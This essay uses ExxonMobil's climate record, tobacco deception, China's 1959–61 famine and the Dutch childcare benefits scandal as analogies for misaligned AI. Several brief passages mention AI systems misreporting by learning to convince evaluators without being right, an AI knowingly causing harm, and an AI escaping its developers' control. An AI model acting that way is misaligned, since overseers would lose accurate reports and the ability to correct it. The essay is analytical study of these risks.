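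In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the company's projections had been. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these 104 texts contained a total of 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, mostly with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside sources.

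The researchers digitised the projections and compared them with temperatures observed up to 2019. A projection can be wrong because of errors in the modelled climate response to carbon dioxide or only because of errors in the assumed emissions. They therefore compared both the warming per decade and the warming relative to the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. They calculated the change in forcing from carbon dioxide as 5.35 × ln(C₁/C₀) watts per square metre, where C₀ is the starting concentration and C₁ the later one, so a doubling gives about 3.7 watts per square metre. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

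Some documents contained several scenarios on one graph, so the researchers also counted each graph or table once:

| What they counted | Passed on warming per decade | Passed on warming relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| 12 separate graphs and tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

This is why Supran and colleagues give a range, 63 to 83 per cent, for the share of projections that proved accurate. On average, ExxonMobil's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, and 18 academic and government models from about the same period projected 0.19°C. The researchers also calculated skill scores, where 100 per cent means a perfect match and zero means no better than assuming no warming. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent on warming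 over time.

In public the company sounded much less certain:

- **Models:** Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to show how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Exxon's own projection of 1982 had put the difference at 1.3°C.
- **Detection:** Company documents from 1979 to 1985 predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role.
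- **Cooling:** Lee Raymond, another chief executive, cast doubt on warming in 1997 by recalling that some of its prophets had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Black had told Exxon's managers to expect the opposite.

Two of the three researchers disclose that they have supported campaigns for investors to sell their fossil fuel shares and have given expert input to lawsuits against the companies. This is a reason to check their choice of quotations. It matters less for the projections, which anyone can compare with the temperature record.

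ExxonMobil's spokesman, Todd Spitler, replied that people who say "Exxon Knew" are wrong, and that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. He told Scientific American that the company's research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the company had not addressed the specifics of the study.

Spitler's reply does not explain the contrast between what the scientists wrote and what the chief executives said, but it does count against the idea that ExxonMobil kept its knowledge secret. Five of the twelve documents with projections were published papers, and if the company's knowledge matched that of government scientists, governments could have acted without seeing its internal memos.

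Information about climate change reached the top of the company but did not change its goal. Black briefed the management committee himself, and managers circulated the 1982 projection widely. An AI system could likewise accurately predict the harm it was about to cause and go ahead, because being able to predict harm does not make a system care about avoiding it.

### Doubt campaigns and lobbying

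An internal Exxon memo from 1988 recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Other organisations did some of this work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, reported in 2007 that ExxonMobil had given nearly $16 million to 43 advocacy groups between 1998 and 2005. The Cato Institute, which received money from the company, published a report in 2004 repeating the story that scientists had once expected cooling.

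ExxonMobil's $16 million over eight years was very little for a company of its size. It is hard to say how many minds the money changed, because Americans' views on climate also follow party loyalty. But the campaign only had to make the science look unsettled, since few politicians will burden voters to solve a problem that may not exist.

Lobbying is better documented, because US law requires lobbyists to report what they spend. In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying Congress about climate legislation between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9 per cent of all lobbying expenditure. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), he identified 64,162 reports from 2,780 organisations. Industries that produce or use fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms by about ten to one.

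Not all of this money was spent opposing climate policy, however. According to DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Industry Outspent Environmentalists and Renewables by 10:1 on Climate Lobbying*, electric utilities spent the most, ahead of oil, gas and coal, and the biggest spenders sometimes lobbied for climate bills. A utility with many nuclear plants might gain from a price on carbon. The total therefore shows how much was at stake for these industries, but it is a poor measure of how hard they obstructed climate policy.

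The Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped US emissions and made companies trade permits, passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate. In 2019, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying by firms on both sides had reduced its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. If that is about right, lobbying substantially hurt the bill's chances, but it could easily have failed anyway.

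Senate Democrats' Special Committee on the Climate Crisis made the much stronger claim that the undue influence of fossil fuel executives was why the United States, almost alone among industrialised countries, had no comprehensive policy to reduce emissions. The claim appears in a party document that argued for changes to campaign finance law. Even if the committee was right about the United States, its answer would not explain why emissions also rose in countries where ExxonMobil had little influence.

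### How much the companies caused

The uncounted-cost example left out the customers. Suppose they gain 8 because the same act gives them cheap heating. The firm and its customers then gain 18 in total while outsiders lose 15, so the act does more good than harm. Some uses of fossil fuel have been like this, particularly where people had no other source of power. Other uses would have stopped if anyone had charged for the damage. Customers ignore the outsiders' loss just as the firm does, and if one company left the market out of conscience, they would buy from another.

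Emmett Connaire is an analyst at Carbon Majors, a database that traces emissions to the companies that produced the fuel. In DeSmog's *Just 36 Companies Drove Half the World’s Climate-Altering Emissions in 2023* (2025), he described the biggest emitters as some of the most obstructive actors in climate policy, and thought this obstruction undermined their argument that they are not responsible because the world needs fuel to grow. A company that meets a demand may still be at fault for blocking policies that would have reduced it, but that makes it responsible for the delay and not for every tonne its customers burned.

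Ownership is a bigger problem for Russell's argument. According to the Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world’s CO2 emissions*, states owned 17 of the 20 companies with the highest emissions in 2024. Straight Arrow News' *More than half of global fossil fuel-related CO2 emissions linked to 36* reports that the five largest state-owned companies accounted for about 17.5 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 2023, and the five largest investor-owned ones for nearly 5 per cent. Investor-owned companies had a larger share in the past, but Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions* still puts their share since the Industrial Revolution at 24 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for state-owned companies.

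A government that owns an oil or coal company can give it a different objective. Most have not done so, because the company brings in revenue, jobs and a secure supply of energy. Like Parliament with the East India Company, these governments share in the proceeds of the company they oversee. Gilliver (2026) reported that many of the state-owned firms with the highest emissions went on to block a roadmap for phasing out fossil fuels at COP30, the 2025 UN climate summit.

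Even without pressure from oil companies, governments have been reluctant to act on climate change, often because of their voters. In 2018 the French government dropped a planned fuel tax increase after weeks of protests by the yellow vests, a movement that began, without oil companies organising it, among drivers angry about the price of diesel.

Russell's word "outwitted" therefore seems wrong. ExxonMobil's scientists were about as good as outside scientists, and its political opponents were mostly not deceived about its aims. The companies did well because their opponents were scattered, the damage came decades after the profit, and billions of people wanted fossil fuels. An AI system might benefit from similar conditions without being superintelligent, so the case is a useful warning about fairly ordinary systems. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that could defeat a determined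 and united humanity, because the industry never faced that kind of opposition.

The industry's objective is also less fixed than Russell's argument requires. If Kuipers is right about American law, company boards have some freedom to put other things ahead of profit. The companies probably delayed climate policy, especially in the United States, and the world may have lost badly needed years as a result. But most of the emissions would probably have happened anyway.

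### Tobacco companies

The case against cigarette makers is clearer, because a court has examined the evidence at length. In January 1954, soon after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, the main American tobacco companies published a joint advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, saying that cigarettes were not harmful to health and promising to support research. Privately, they knew that cigarettes were harmful, and in 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product".

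The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written with the Mafia in mind. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine, among other things. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009.

The penalties were light. The government had sought $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court had already ruled that the law did not allow this. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, which began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017, after years of argument over the wording.

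American smoking had been falling long before the judgment. About 42 per cent of adults smoked in 1965, 21 per cent in 2006 and 11 per cent in 2023. Health warnings, advertising bans, taxes and smoke-free laws caused most of the decline, and a 1998 settlement with the states contributed by raising prices. So regulation can greatly reduce the harm from a deceitful industry, but the decline took more than half a century, and the tobacco companies are still in business. Their history also shows that an organisation can knowingly sell a deadly product for decades, even if it would refuse to destroy humanity, as critics of the AI comparison point out.

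Tobacco was an easier problem than fossil fuels in one respect, because smokers suffer most of the damage themselves and learning about it gives them a reason to quit. A driver who learns that petrol damages the climate still gets all the benefit of the journey and suffers only a tiny part of the damage.

### Lawsuits and emissions in 2025 and 2026

Nine US states and dozens of cities and counties have sued energy companies over climate change. In the most important case, Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018. Boulder accuses them of misleading the public about their products and wants them to pay towards the cost of wildfires, heat and other damage. The companies deny wrongdoing. In May 2025 Colorado's supreme court let the case proceed, and they appealed to the US Supreme Court with the support of the Trump administration.

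The justices heard the appeal on 5 October 2026. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reports the companies' main argument, that federal law governs pollution across state lines. Their lawyer warned that 90,000 local governments could otherwise make energy policy through juries. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to earlier suits against tobacco and opioid companies, calling it "chapter three". A decision should come by the summer of 2027. It may settle very little, because the justices could find that the case reached them too early, as National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains.

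Results elsewhere are mixed. Honolulu's suit is going ahead, but courts have dismissed cases from Annapolis, Charleston and the state of New Jersey, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future of Climate*. *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case* (Adlin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a court official in Washington state refused the companies a quick appeal in a suit by two Native American tribes. New York instead passed a Climate Change Superfund Act, which would make companies pay for past emissions. Two federal courts have struck it down, according to *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026).

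Even a victory for Boulder might do little to reduce emissions. Its lawyer told the justices that the companies could keep selling as much fuel as properly informed consumers would buy. Damages on that basis would punish the deception, but the companies would still not pay for most of the harm their fuel causes.

Emissions may nevertheless be close to a peak. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. Emissions could rise instead, since Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions in* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. The conflict in Iran cut oil use, perhaps only briefly. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, are still rising, to a projected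 43.3 billion tonnes.

The longer trend is more encouraging. Total emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China. Fossil fuel companies need customers, who can leave if they find cheaper power, without having to win a lawsuit or an election. But this check on the companies has come late. The world can emit about 150 billion tonnes more before warming reaches 1.5°C, less than four years' worth at the present rate.

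## The Chinese state and the famine of 1959–1961

Some participants in the debate consider governments a better comparison for AI than companies, and few governments have unintentionally done as much harm to their own people as China's did in the famine of 1959–1961. Chinese farmers in the late 1950s could not abandon the state the way customers can abandon an oil company if they find cheaper power. The state was the only legal buyer of their grain, and it kept them from moving away when the food ran out. Between 1959 and 1961 at least 16 million of them died, and perhaps far more, while China exported grain for most of that time.

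### Targets for steel and grain

In November 1957 Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. The campaign that followed was the Great Leap Forward. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*, Mao also wanted China to reach communism before the Soviet Union. In August 1958 the leadership set a steel target of 10.7 million tonnes for the year, twice the output of 1957, and villagers melted down pots and tools in home-made furnaces to help meet it. The grain target for 1959 was 525 million tonnes, more than two and a half times the real harvest of 1958.

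The Leap took workers out of farming. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, report that 41 million people, about a fifth of the farm labour force, left agriculture between 1957 and 1958. Those who stayed worked in communes, ate in communal kitchens and gained nothing by working harder. After each harvest the state took grain for the cities, for its reserves and to trade abroad for machinery. In principle it left farmers enough to live on and to sow the next crop.

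### Why officials exaggerated the harvest

In early 1958 Mao made Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, two senior colleagues who had urged caution, confess to mistakes. Some provincial leaders who shared their doubts lost their posts, while enthusiasts won promotion. Other officials saw that enthusiasm was rewarded and exaggerated their harvests. On 8 June a commune in Henan province reported a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare, many times what Chinese farmers normally achieved, and by September officials in Qinghai were claiming 64 tonnes. The highest claim for rice was about 450 tonnes per hectare, nearly a hundred times today's world average. People called these record claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

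Provinces exaggerated their harvests too. For 1958, Shandong reported four times its real harvest and Sichuan reported twice its own. Jilin exaggerated least of the 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list, by 13 per cent. Leaders in Beijing knew that the numbers were inflated, but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture allowed for exaggeration and told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. It was really about 200 million. Mao had begun to worry about what to do with the supposed surplus and proposed sowing less grain, and the sown area fell by 9 per cent in 1959.

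The central government had little to check the reports against. It had closed the grain markets, so it could not detect a shortage from rising prices, and newspapers reported only successes. Local statistical offices answered to the officials whose results they measured. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the true figures in case the central government asked for them.

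Some village leaders had long under-reported harvests to keep food for their neighbours or themselves, so anyone who honestly reported a shortage looked like someone hiding grain. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein (2013), reviewing *The Great Famine in China, 1958–1962*, a collection of Party documents, describes how this suspicion led senior officials in one Sichuan county to torture their subordinates to make them find hidden grain. The subordinates then went home and tortured villagers. One commune secretary announced that any official who did not join in the beatings was a rightist, meaning an enemy of the Party's line.

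### Harvests, exports and deaths

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives harvest and procurement figures for 19 provinces with 77 per cent of the population. The export and death figures from Fan and colleagues cover the whole country.

| Year | Harvest, million tonnes (Meng and colleagues) | Share the state took | Net grain exports, million tonnes (Fan and colleagues) | Excess deaths, millions |
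|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 133 | 15% | 1.9 | – |
| 1958 | 142 | 19% | 2.7 | up to 1 |
| 1959 | 123 | 24% | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 106 | 19% | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 1961 | 101 | 16% | −4.5 (imports) | 2.1 |

An autumn harvest feeds people mostly in the following year, so the grain the state took in late 1959 was missing in 1960, when most of the victims died. The state took 28 per cent of the country's grain in 1959, up from about 17 per cent in the early 1950s, according to *The Evolution of Intersectoral Financial Relations between Industry and Agriculture* (2026). Net grain exports in 1959 would have fed about 22 million people for a year at 1,871 calories a day, which Meng and colleagues treat as enough for heavy work and healthy children.

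The deaths in the table add up to about 17 million, near the bottom of the range of estimates (16.5 to 45 million). Nobody recorded which deaths the famine had caused, so researchers estimate how many people died and subtract the number who would have died anyway. Both numbers are uncertain. Official death rates, which rose from an average of 12.1 per thousand in 1954–58 to 25.5 in 1960, miss people whose deaths nobody registered. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) gives a range of 18 to 32.5 million among specialist demographers. The historian Frank Dikötter reached 45 million by scaling up the top of that range, because archives often reported more deaths than published local histories did.

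Ó Gráda objects that Dikötter assumed a normal death rate of only 10 per thousand, which seems too low for one of the poorest countries on earth. China had about 660 million people, so raising the assumed rate by one per thousand lowers the estimated toll over three years by about 2 million. *Tombstone*, a review in the London Review of Books, calls Dikötter's figure 10 million higher than most experts' but not preposterous. The reviewed book, by the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng, estimates 36 million deaths. Yang's larger figure of 76 million also includes 40 million births that never happened, according to the History News Network.

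### Why fertile regions suffered more

One would expect people in fertile regions to get through a bad harvest better than others. Meng and colleagues found the opposite.

Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside kept about 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they consider necessary to prevent mass death. Ó Gráda warns that the margin would be much narrower if the official output figures were still too high or referred to unhusked grain. But unless the figures are badly wrong, millions starved because the remaining food was very unevenly distributed.

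Harvest reports from the Leap are unreliable, so the researchers estimated each province's harvest with a formula based on its weather, soil, land area and rural population. They fitted the formula to the years before and after the Leap, when it explained 93 per cent of the variation in output. They then compared the estimated harvests with deaths in the following year. In the famine years, a province with 10 per cent more grain per person had a little over 1 per cent more deaths, while in normal years there was no clear relationship.

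A check used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth in 511 counties. A small number of survivors from a given year suggests that many babies died or that few were born. Counties with better natural conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors from the famine years, and this result does not depend on what officials reported at the time. Political zeal does not seem to explain the pattern, since the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous.

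Their explanation is that the state set quotas in advance, from harvest data that were often two or more years old, and took a larger share from regions that it expected to produce more. Suppose that two regions each need 60 units of grain:

| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 100 | 70 |
| Quota | 40 | 10 |
| Actual harvest, a fifth lower | 80 | 56 |
| Left after the quota | **40** | **46** |

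If the harvests had come in as expected, both regions would have kept the 60 they needed. After the bad harvest, the first region still grows more than the second but has less to eat. Each region keeps what it needs minus the amount by which its harvest falls short of expectations. When every harvest is a fifth below expectations, a region with expected harvest E keeps 60 − 0.2E, so regions with higher expected harvests keep less.

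Suppose each region needs at least 42 units to survive. The second region goes hungry and the first starves, although an equal split of the remaining 86 would have given each 43, enough to survive. The cities still receive their full 50 units. To leave both regions with 60, the state would have had to take 20 from the first and give 4 to the second, leaving only 16 for the cities. Exaggeration makes things worse. If officials in the first region had led planners to expect 120, the quota would have been 60, and the region would have kept only 20.

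Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths. Ó Gráda, however, found that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and where harvests fell most. The findings may be compatible, since a region can grow a lot of grain per person and still be poor, but Ó Gráda puts more weight on China's poverty.

Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was this rigid. When floods ruined crops along the Yangtze in 1954, the government cut grain procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain in. Between 1954 and 1962, procurement rose and fell with the harvest in every year except 1959 and 1960. This suggests that Beijing could lower the quotas when it knew and accepted that a harvest had failed.

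### Lushan and the punishment of critics

By the end of 1958 Mao had good reason to suspect that something was wrong. He had expressed concern about 40,000 deaths from hunger in Yunnan province. According to *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), he also recognised that officials' fear of seeming rightist was a major cause of such abuses.

In July 1959, when Party leaders met at Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Leap's excesses and the false reports. The letter did not mention famine, but if the leadership had acted on it, the state might have taken less grain that autumn. Instead Mao dismissed Peng and launched a new campaign against rightists. Its organisers branded 3.65 million officials as rightists, and the Party later acknowledged that 70 per cent of the labels were wrong. In Guizhou, a county secretary had the police withhold 100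 letters. A local official who had written to Mao about mass starvation ended up doing hard labour.

Bad statistics cannot be the whole explanation. *The physics of large-scale food crises*, a 2018 paper, lists a news report, dated 27 August 1959, that China had announced that its 1958 figures were too high and had lowered its goals for 1959. The state then took a record share of the harvest.

Fan and colleagues tried to infer from grain transfers which officials knew about the shortage. The central government decided how much grain each province sent to the rest of the country, while provincial officials decided how much procured grain to sell back to their own villages. Officials in the worst-hit provinces were already selling more back in 1959, so they evidently knew of the shortage. The central government did not reduce its demands on those provinces until 1961, and the researchers conclude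 that it had not known. But this assumes that Mao would have sent help if he had known, which historians dispute.

At a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, Mao said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, takes the remark as evidence that Mao knew of the horror and pressed for more grain anyway. Bernstein thinks Mao was exaggerating for effect, as he often did, and points out that Mao worried shortly afterwards about 25 million people at risk of starvation. The historian Anthony Garnaut argues that Mao was talking about cancelling half of a list of industrial projects. Others object to focusing so much on one man. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, uses county records to dispute that responsibility lies only with Mao and the central leadership.

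Bernstein's view seems the most plausible. In early 1960, Mao probably did not know how many people were dying, but he had seen the effects of the first round of the Leap and had punished the people most likely to tell him about the effects of the second.

### Sen on famine and the press

The economist Amartya Sen argued in his *Morgenthau Memorial Lecture* (1997) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Rulers do not starve in a famine, but elections and opposition parties give them a political reason to prevent one, and newspapers report hunger that their subordinates would rather hide from them. India has had several severe crop failures since independence, but nothing like China's famine of 1959–61. Sen argues that China's disastrous policy could continue for three years because there was no opposition in parliament or the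 press to attack it.

*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) presents the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67 as a counterexample to Sen's theory. Estimates of the deaths there differ widely, but all are far below the Chinese toll. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argues that Zimbabwe was a democracy in the sense Sen's theory requires, because voters could remove its president and newspapers would report a famine. Zimbabwe is a weak counterexample, however, because the same post describes harassment of journalists and widespread censorship.

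Sen himself pointed out a more serious limitation. In 1989 he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had caused. A free press and elections seem to be good at stopping sudden disasters that make news, but much worse at reducing chronic hunger.

It is unclear which half of Sen's argument matters more in the Chinese case. A free press would have told Mao about the famine if he did not know. If he knew and did not care enough, it would have taken voters or rivals with the power to make him stop.

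### What ended the policy

In October 1960 Mao received a report from Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, where hunger and violence had killed just over a million people, about one in seven. The report shocked him. He no longer trusted what his colleagues told him and sent his bodyguards back to their home villages to see what was happening. Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, visited his home province of Hunan in 1961 and came back a harsh critic of the Great Leap Forward.

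The government then acted fairly quickly, sending workers back to the farms, lowering procurement and letting families grow and cook their own food again. It also bought 5.8 million tonnes of grain abroad in 1961, including wheat from Canada. By 1962 the death rate was 10.3 per thousand (*Gender-Specific Effects of Prenatal Famine Exposure on Educational Attainment*, 2026), which is below the average before the famine. The state still set quotas in advance, but by 1965 it took only about a tenth of the harvest, so a mistaken quota would leave farmers with far more to eat than it had during the famine.

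Mao blamed the disaster on bad weather and on class enemies among local officials. He lost influence to Liu after a large Party meeting in 1962, but in 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, partly to remove Liu. Liu had done more than any other leader to reverse the policy, but he died in custody in 1969, faring no better than Peng, who had criticised it at Lushan.

### Error, fear, ideology and indifference

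Some of the harm came from indifference. City rations mostly stayed above subsistence while farmers starved, and the planners' targets measured how much grain was delivered, not whether farmers had eaten. But the state did care somewhat about farmers. The quotas were supposed to leave them enough, the state needed their labour, and the Party had come to power with their support. A misaligned AI's goal might not include people at all.

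The leaders' overestimates of the harvest also contributed to the famine, and ideology made the error hard to correct. Leaders convinced that communes must raise output would take a failed harvest as evidence of sabotage or hidden grain, so more accurate reports would only have led them to suspect more people. Nobody knows whether an AI system could become attached to a belief in this way, but it could cause harm without such a belief if it foresaw the harm and carried on, as ExxonMobil did.

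The false reporting that fear produced among officials has an obvious counterpart in AI systems, though fear itself does not. Officials learned to supply the numbers that their superiors rewarded, just as the AI systems in the experiment described earlier learned to convince evaluators without being right more often. A developer that badly wanted good news and relied on AI systems to report on their own work would be in much the same position as Mao in 1958.

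The famine is a poor precedent for permanent loss of control. Mao and his colleagues never lost the power to change course, and they reversed most of the policy within about a year of accepting the facts. Though ruthless, they did not want mass death, and it threatened their own position. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control might have neither of these reasons to stop. Even in China, most of the famine's victims were dead by the time the Xinyang report reached Mao, fifteen months after Lushan.

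## The Dutch tax authority and the childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority ruined families over mistakes in their childcare paperwork, even though the Netherlands has independent courts and the elections and free press that Sen argued protect people from famine. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and some lost their jobs, homes, health or marriages (DutchNews.nl, 2021). From 2013 it also used a self-learning algorithm to help decide whom to investigate, so this case involves an AI system as well as a bureaucracy.

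### How parents came under suspicion

The Dutch state began paying childcare benefit in 2005. The benefit covers part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for the richest families to 96 per cent for the poorest. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare use, and settles the account later. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, the authority's computers were so inadequate until 2011 that it sometimes checked a claim five years after paying it.

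In 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. Politicians wanted tougher action, and the authority began to select childcare claims with a risk model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked:

1. The model learned from past applications that the authority had classed as correct or incorrect.
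2. Each new application received points for several dozen risk factors, one of which was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The more it resembled past incorrect applications, the higher its total score.
3. The authority automatically approved applications with low scores. It suspended payments to the parents with the highest scores and passed their files to an official.
4. The official, who could label a parent a fraudster, had no information about why the score was high.

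The authority suspected other parents because of the childcare agency they used. A special team investigated agencies that might be organising fraud, and the authority could then stop benefits for all of an agency's customers before checking any of them individually. A senior official estimated that 80 per cent of such customers were "bad" and 20 per cent "good", but admitted to the 2020 inquiry that he had no particular evidence for these figures.

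The best-known investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency called Dadim. In April 2014 the authority decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. Its inspectors did not visit the agency until late May. After talking to prosecutors, they concluded there was no evidence of fraud there. The authority still pursued the parents, many of whom had to repay their benefits for 2012 to 2014.

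### From a small error to a year's benefit

The authority asked parents it suspected of fraud for many documents. If a signature was missing, or the documents did not show that the parents had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority could cut their benefit for the whole year to zero. The parents then had to repay all of it, even though the money had already gone to the childminder.

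Bert Marseille, a law professor, gave the 2020 inquiry an example. Suppose a parent receives €10,000 in benefit and should contribute €1,000, but cannot account for €100 of that contribution. The authority could have responded in any of these ways:

| Approach | The parent repays |
|---|---|
| Reclaim only the missing contribution | €100 |
| Reduce the benefit by the same proportion, 10 per cent | €1,000 |
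| All or nothing | €10,000 |

The all-or-nothing approach was hardest on poor parents because the state paid a larger share of their childcare costs. At a share of 96 per cent, the benefit was 24 times the parent's own contribution, so a poor parent who failed to pay a contribution of €400 would have to repay €9,600. For the same missing contribution, a parent in the highest income group would have to repay only €200.

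Parents who could not afford this could ask for a personal repayment plan, under which they would pay what they could for two years and the authority would then largely stop pursuing the debt. But the authority refused such plans to anyone it considered guilty of malice or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, about €417 a month in Marseille's example, or risk losing their car or home.

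A memo of February 2016 proposed that the authority should automatically apply this label to anyone who owed more than €3,000. Amnesty International treats this as the authority's practice, but the 2020 inquiry could not establish what became of the proposal. If officials followed it, the parent in the example would have counted as malicious only because the authority had demanded €10,000 instead of €1,000. The authority applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later sample suggested that it was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases.

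### Why appeals failed

Parents could object to a decision, but the authority often did not tell them which document was missing or wrong, so they hardly knew what to argue. In the CAF 11 case, it ignored objections for as long as two years. In December 2018, the new head of the benefits department postponed another 1,950 objections by six weeks because the staff responsible for them had been busy meeting a financial target.

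Parents who went to court often lost as well. In 2009 the authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could reclaim the whole benefit from parents who had not paid their contribution to the childcare costs. He recommended assessing each case individually and setting a lower benefit, but said it could be argued that the law allowed the authority to reclaim everything. The authority chose this stricter reading without consulting politicians and asked the courts to confirm it. After the Council of State, the highest administrative court, confirmed it, the authority began to treat its own choice as a legal requirement.

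The court's support also led a minister to set aside his doubts. In December 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, approved a plan to ask the customers of one agency only for their missing contributions. Two days later the Council of State upheld a demand for full repayment. Weekers's officials then told him he had no legal alternative to demanding it in full, and he gave way.

In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading, although parliament had not changed the law. This suggests a more lenient reading had been possible all along. Marseille thought the courts would have accepted one if the authority had proposed it in 2009.

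### Which causes mattered most

The law made harsh decisions more likely because it had no hardship clause, which would have let the authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended such a clause in 2004. The government refused because it wanted the authority to process huge numbers of payments like a machine, and exceptions would have slowed the process.

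But the all-or-nothing reading of the law probably did the most damage. If the authority had reduced benefits in proportion to the error, far fewer families would have been ruined. A parent suspected over a missing €100 would have faced an anxious wait and a bill for €1,000.

The authority also had a financial reason to be strict. The government gave it €25 million a year for extra checks, and it had to earn that money back by reducing incorrect payments. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the benefits department, said the savings came from regular work, such as rejecting applications from people who weren't entitled to benefits. If so, the authority could have met its savings target without taking money from honest parents. But money withheld from those parents also counted toward the target, which made it a poor measure of how much fraud the authority stopped.

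The risk model had more effect on which parents were harmed than on how badly they were harmed. The authority had adopted the all-or-nothing reading of the law four years before it introduced the model, and the CAF 11 parents came under suspicion through their childcare agency. Something like the scandal would therefore probably have happened without an algorithm. Officials also discriminated without using one. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

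The model may still have made discrimination worse, because it learned from the authority's past decisions. If officials had been quicker to find fault with foreigners' applications, the model would have learned to give such applications higher scores. A high score gave an official a reason to distrust a parent but did not show what might be wrong. This probably encouraged officials to keep looking until they found some mistake.

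### What the investigations found

The 2020 inquiry concluded that parliament, the tax authority and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The Dutch data protection authority had already examined the risk model, so the inquiry did not. The regulator found that the model's use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. These fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so they were probably a weak deterrent.

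Amnesty International said the tax authority's use of citizenship was racial profiling. The government replied that considering whether someone was a Dutch citizen did not make nationality a risk factor. This is a poor defence, because the check counted against every applicant without Dutch nationality.

*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the Dutch House of Representatives' 2024 report from a second parliamentary inquiry, put more of the blame on parliament itself. Members had passed bad laws and failed to repair them, and together with journalists they had pushed for a tough policy on fraud. The inquiry also found that administrative courts had known how devastating the results were. It warned that the underlying patterns persisted and that more scandals could follow.

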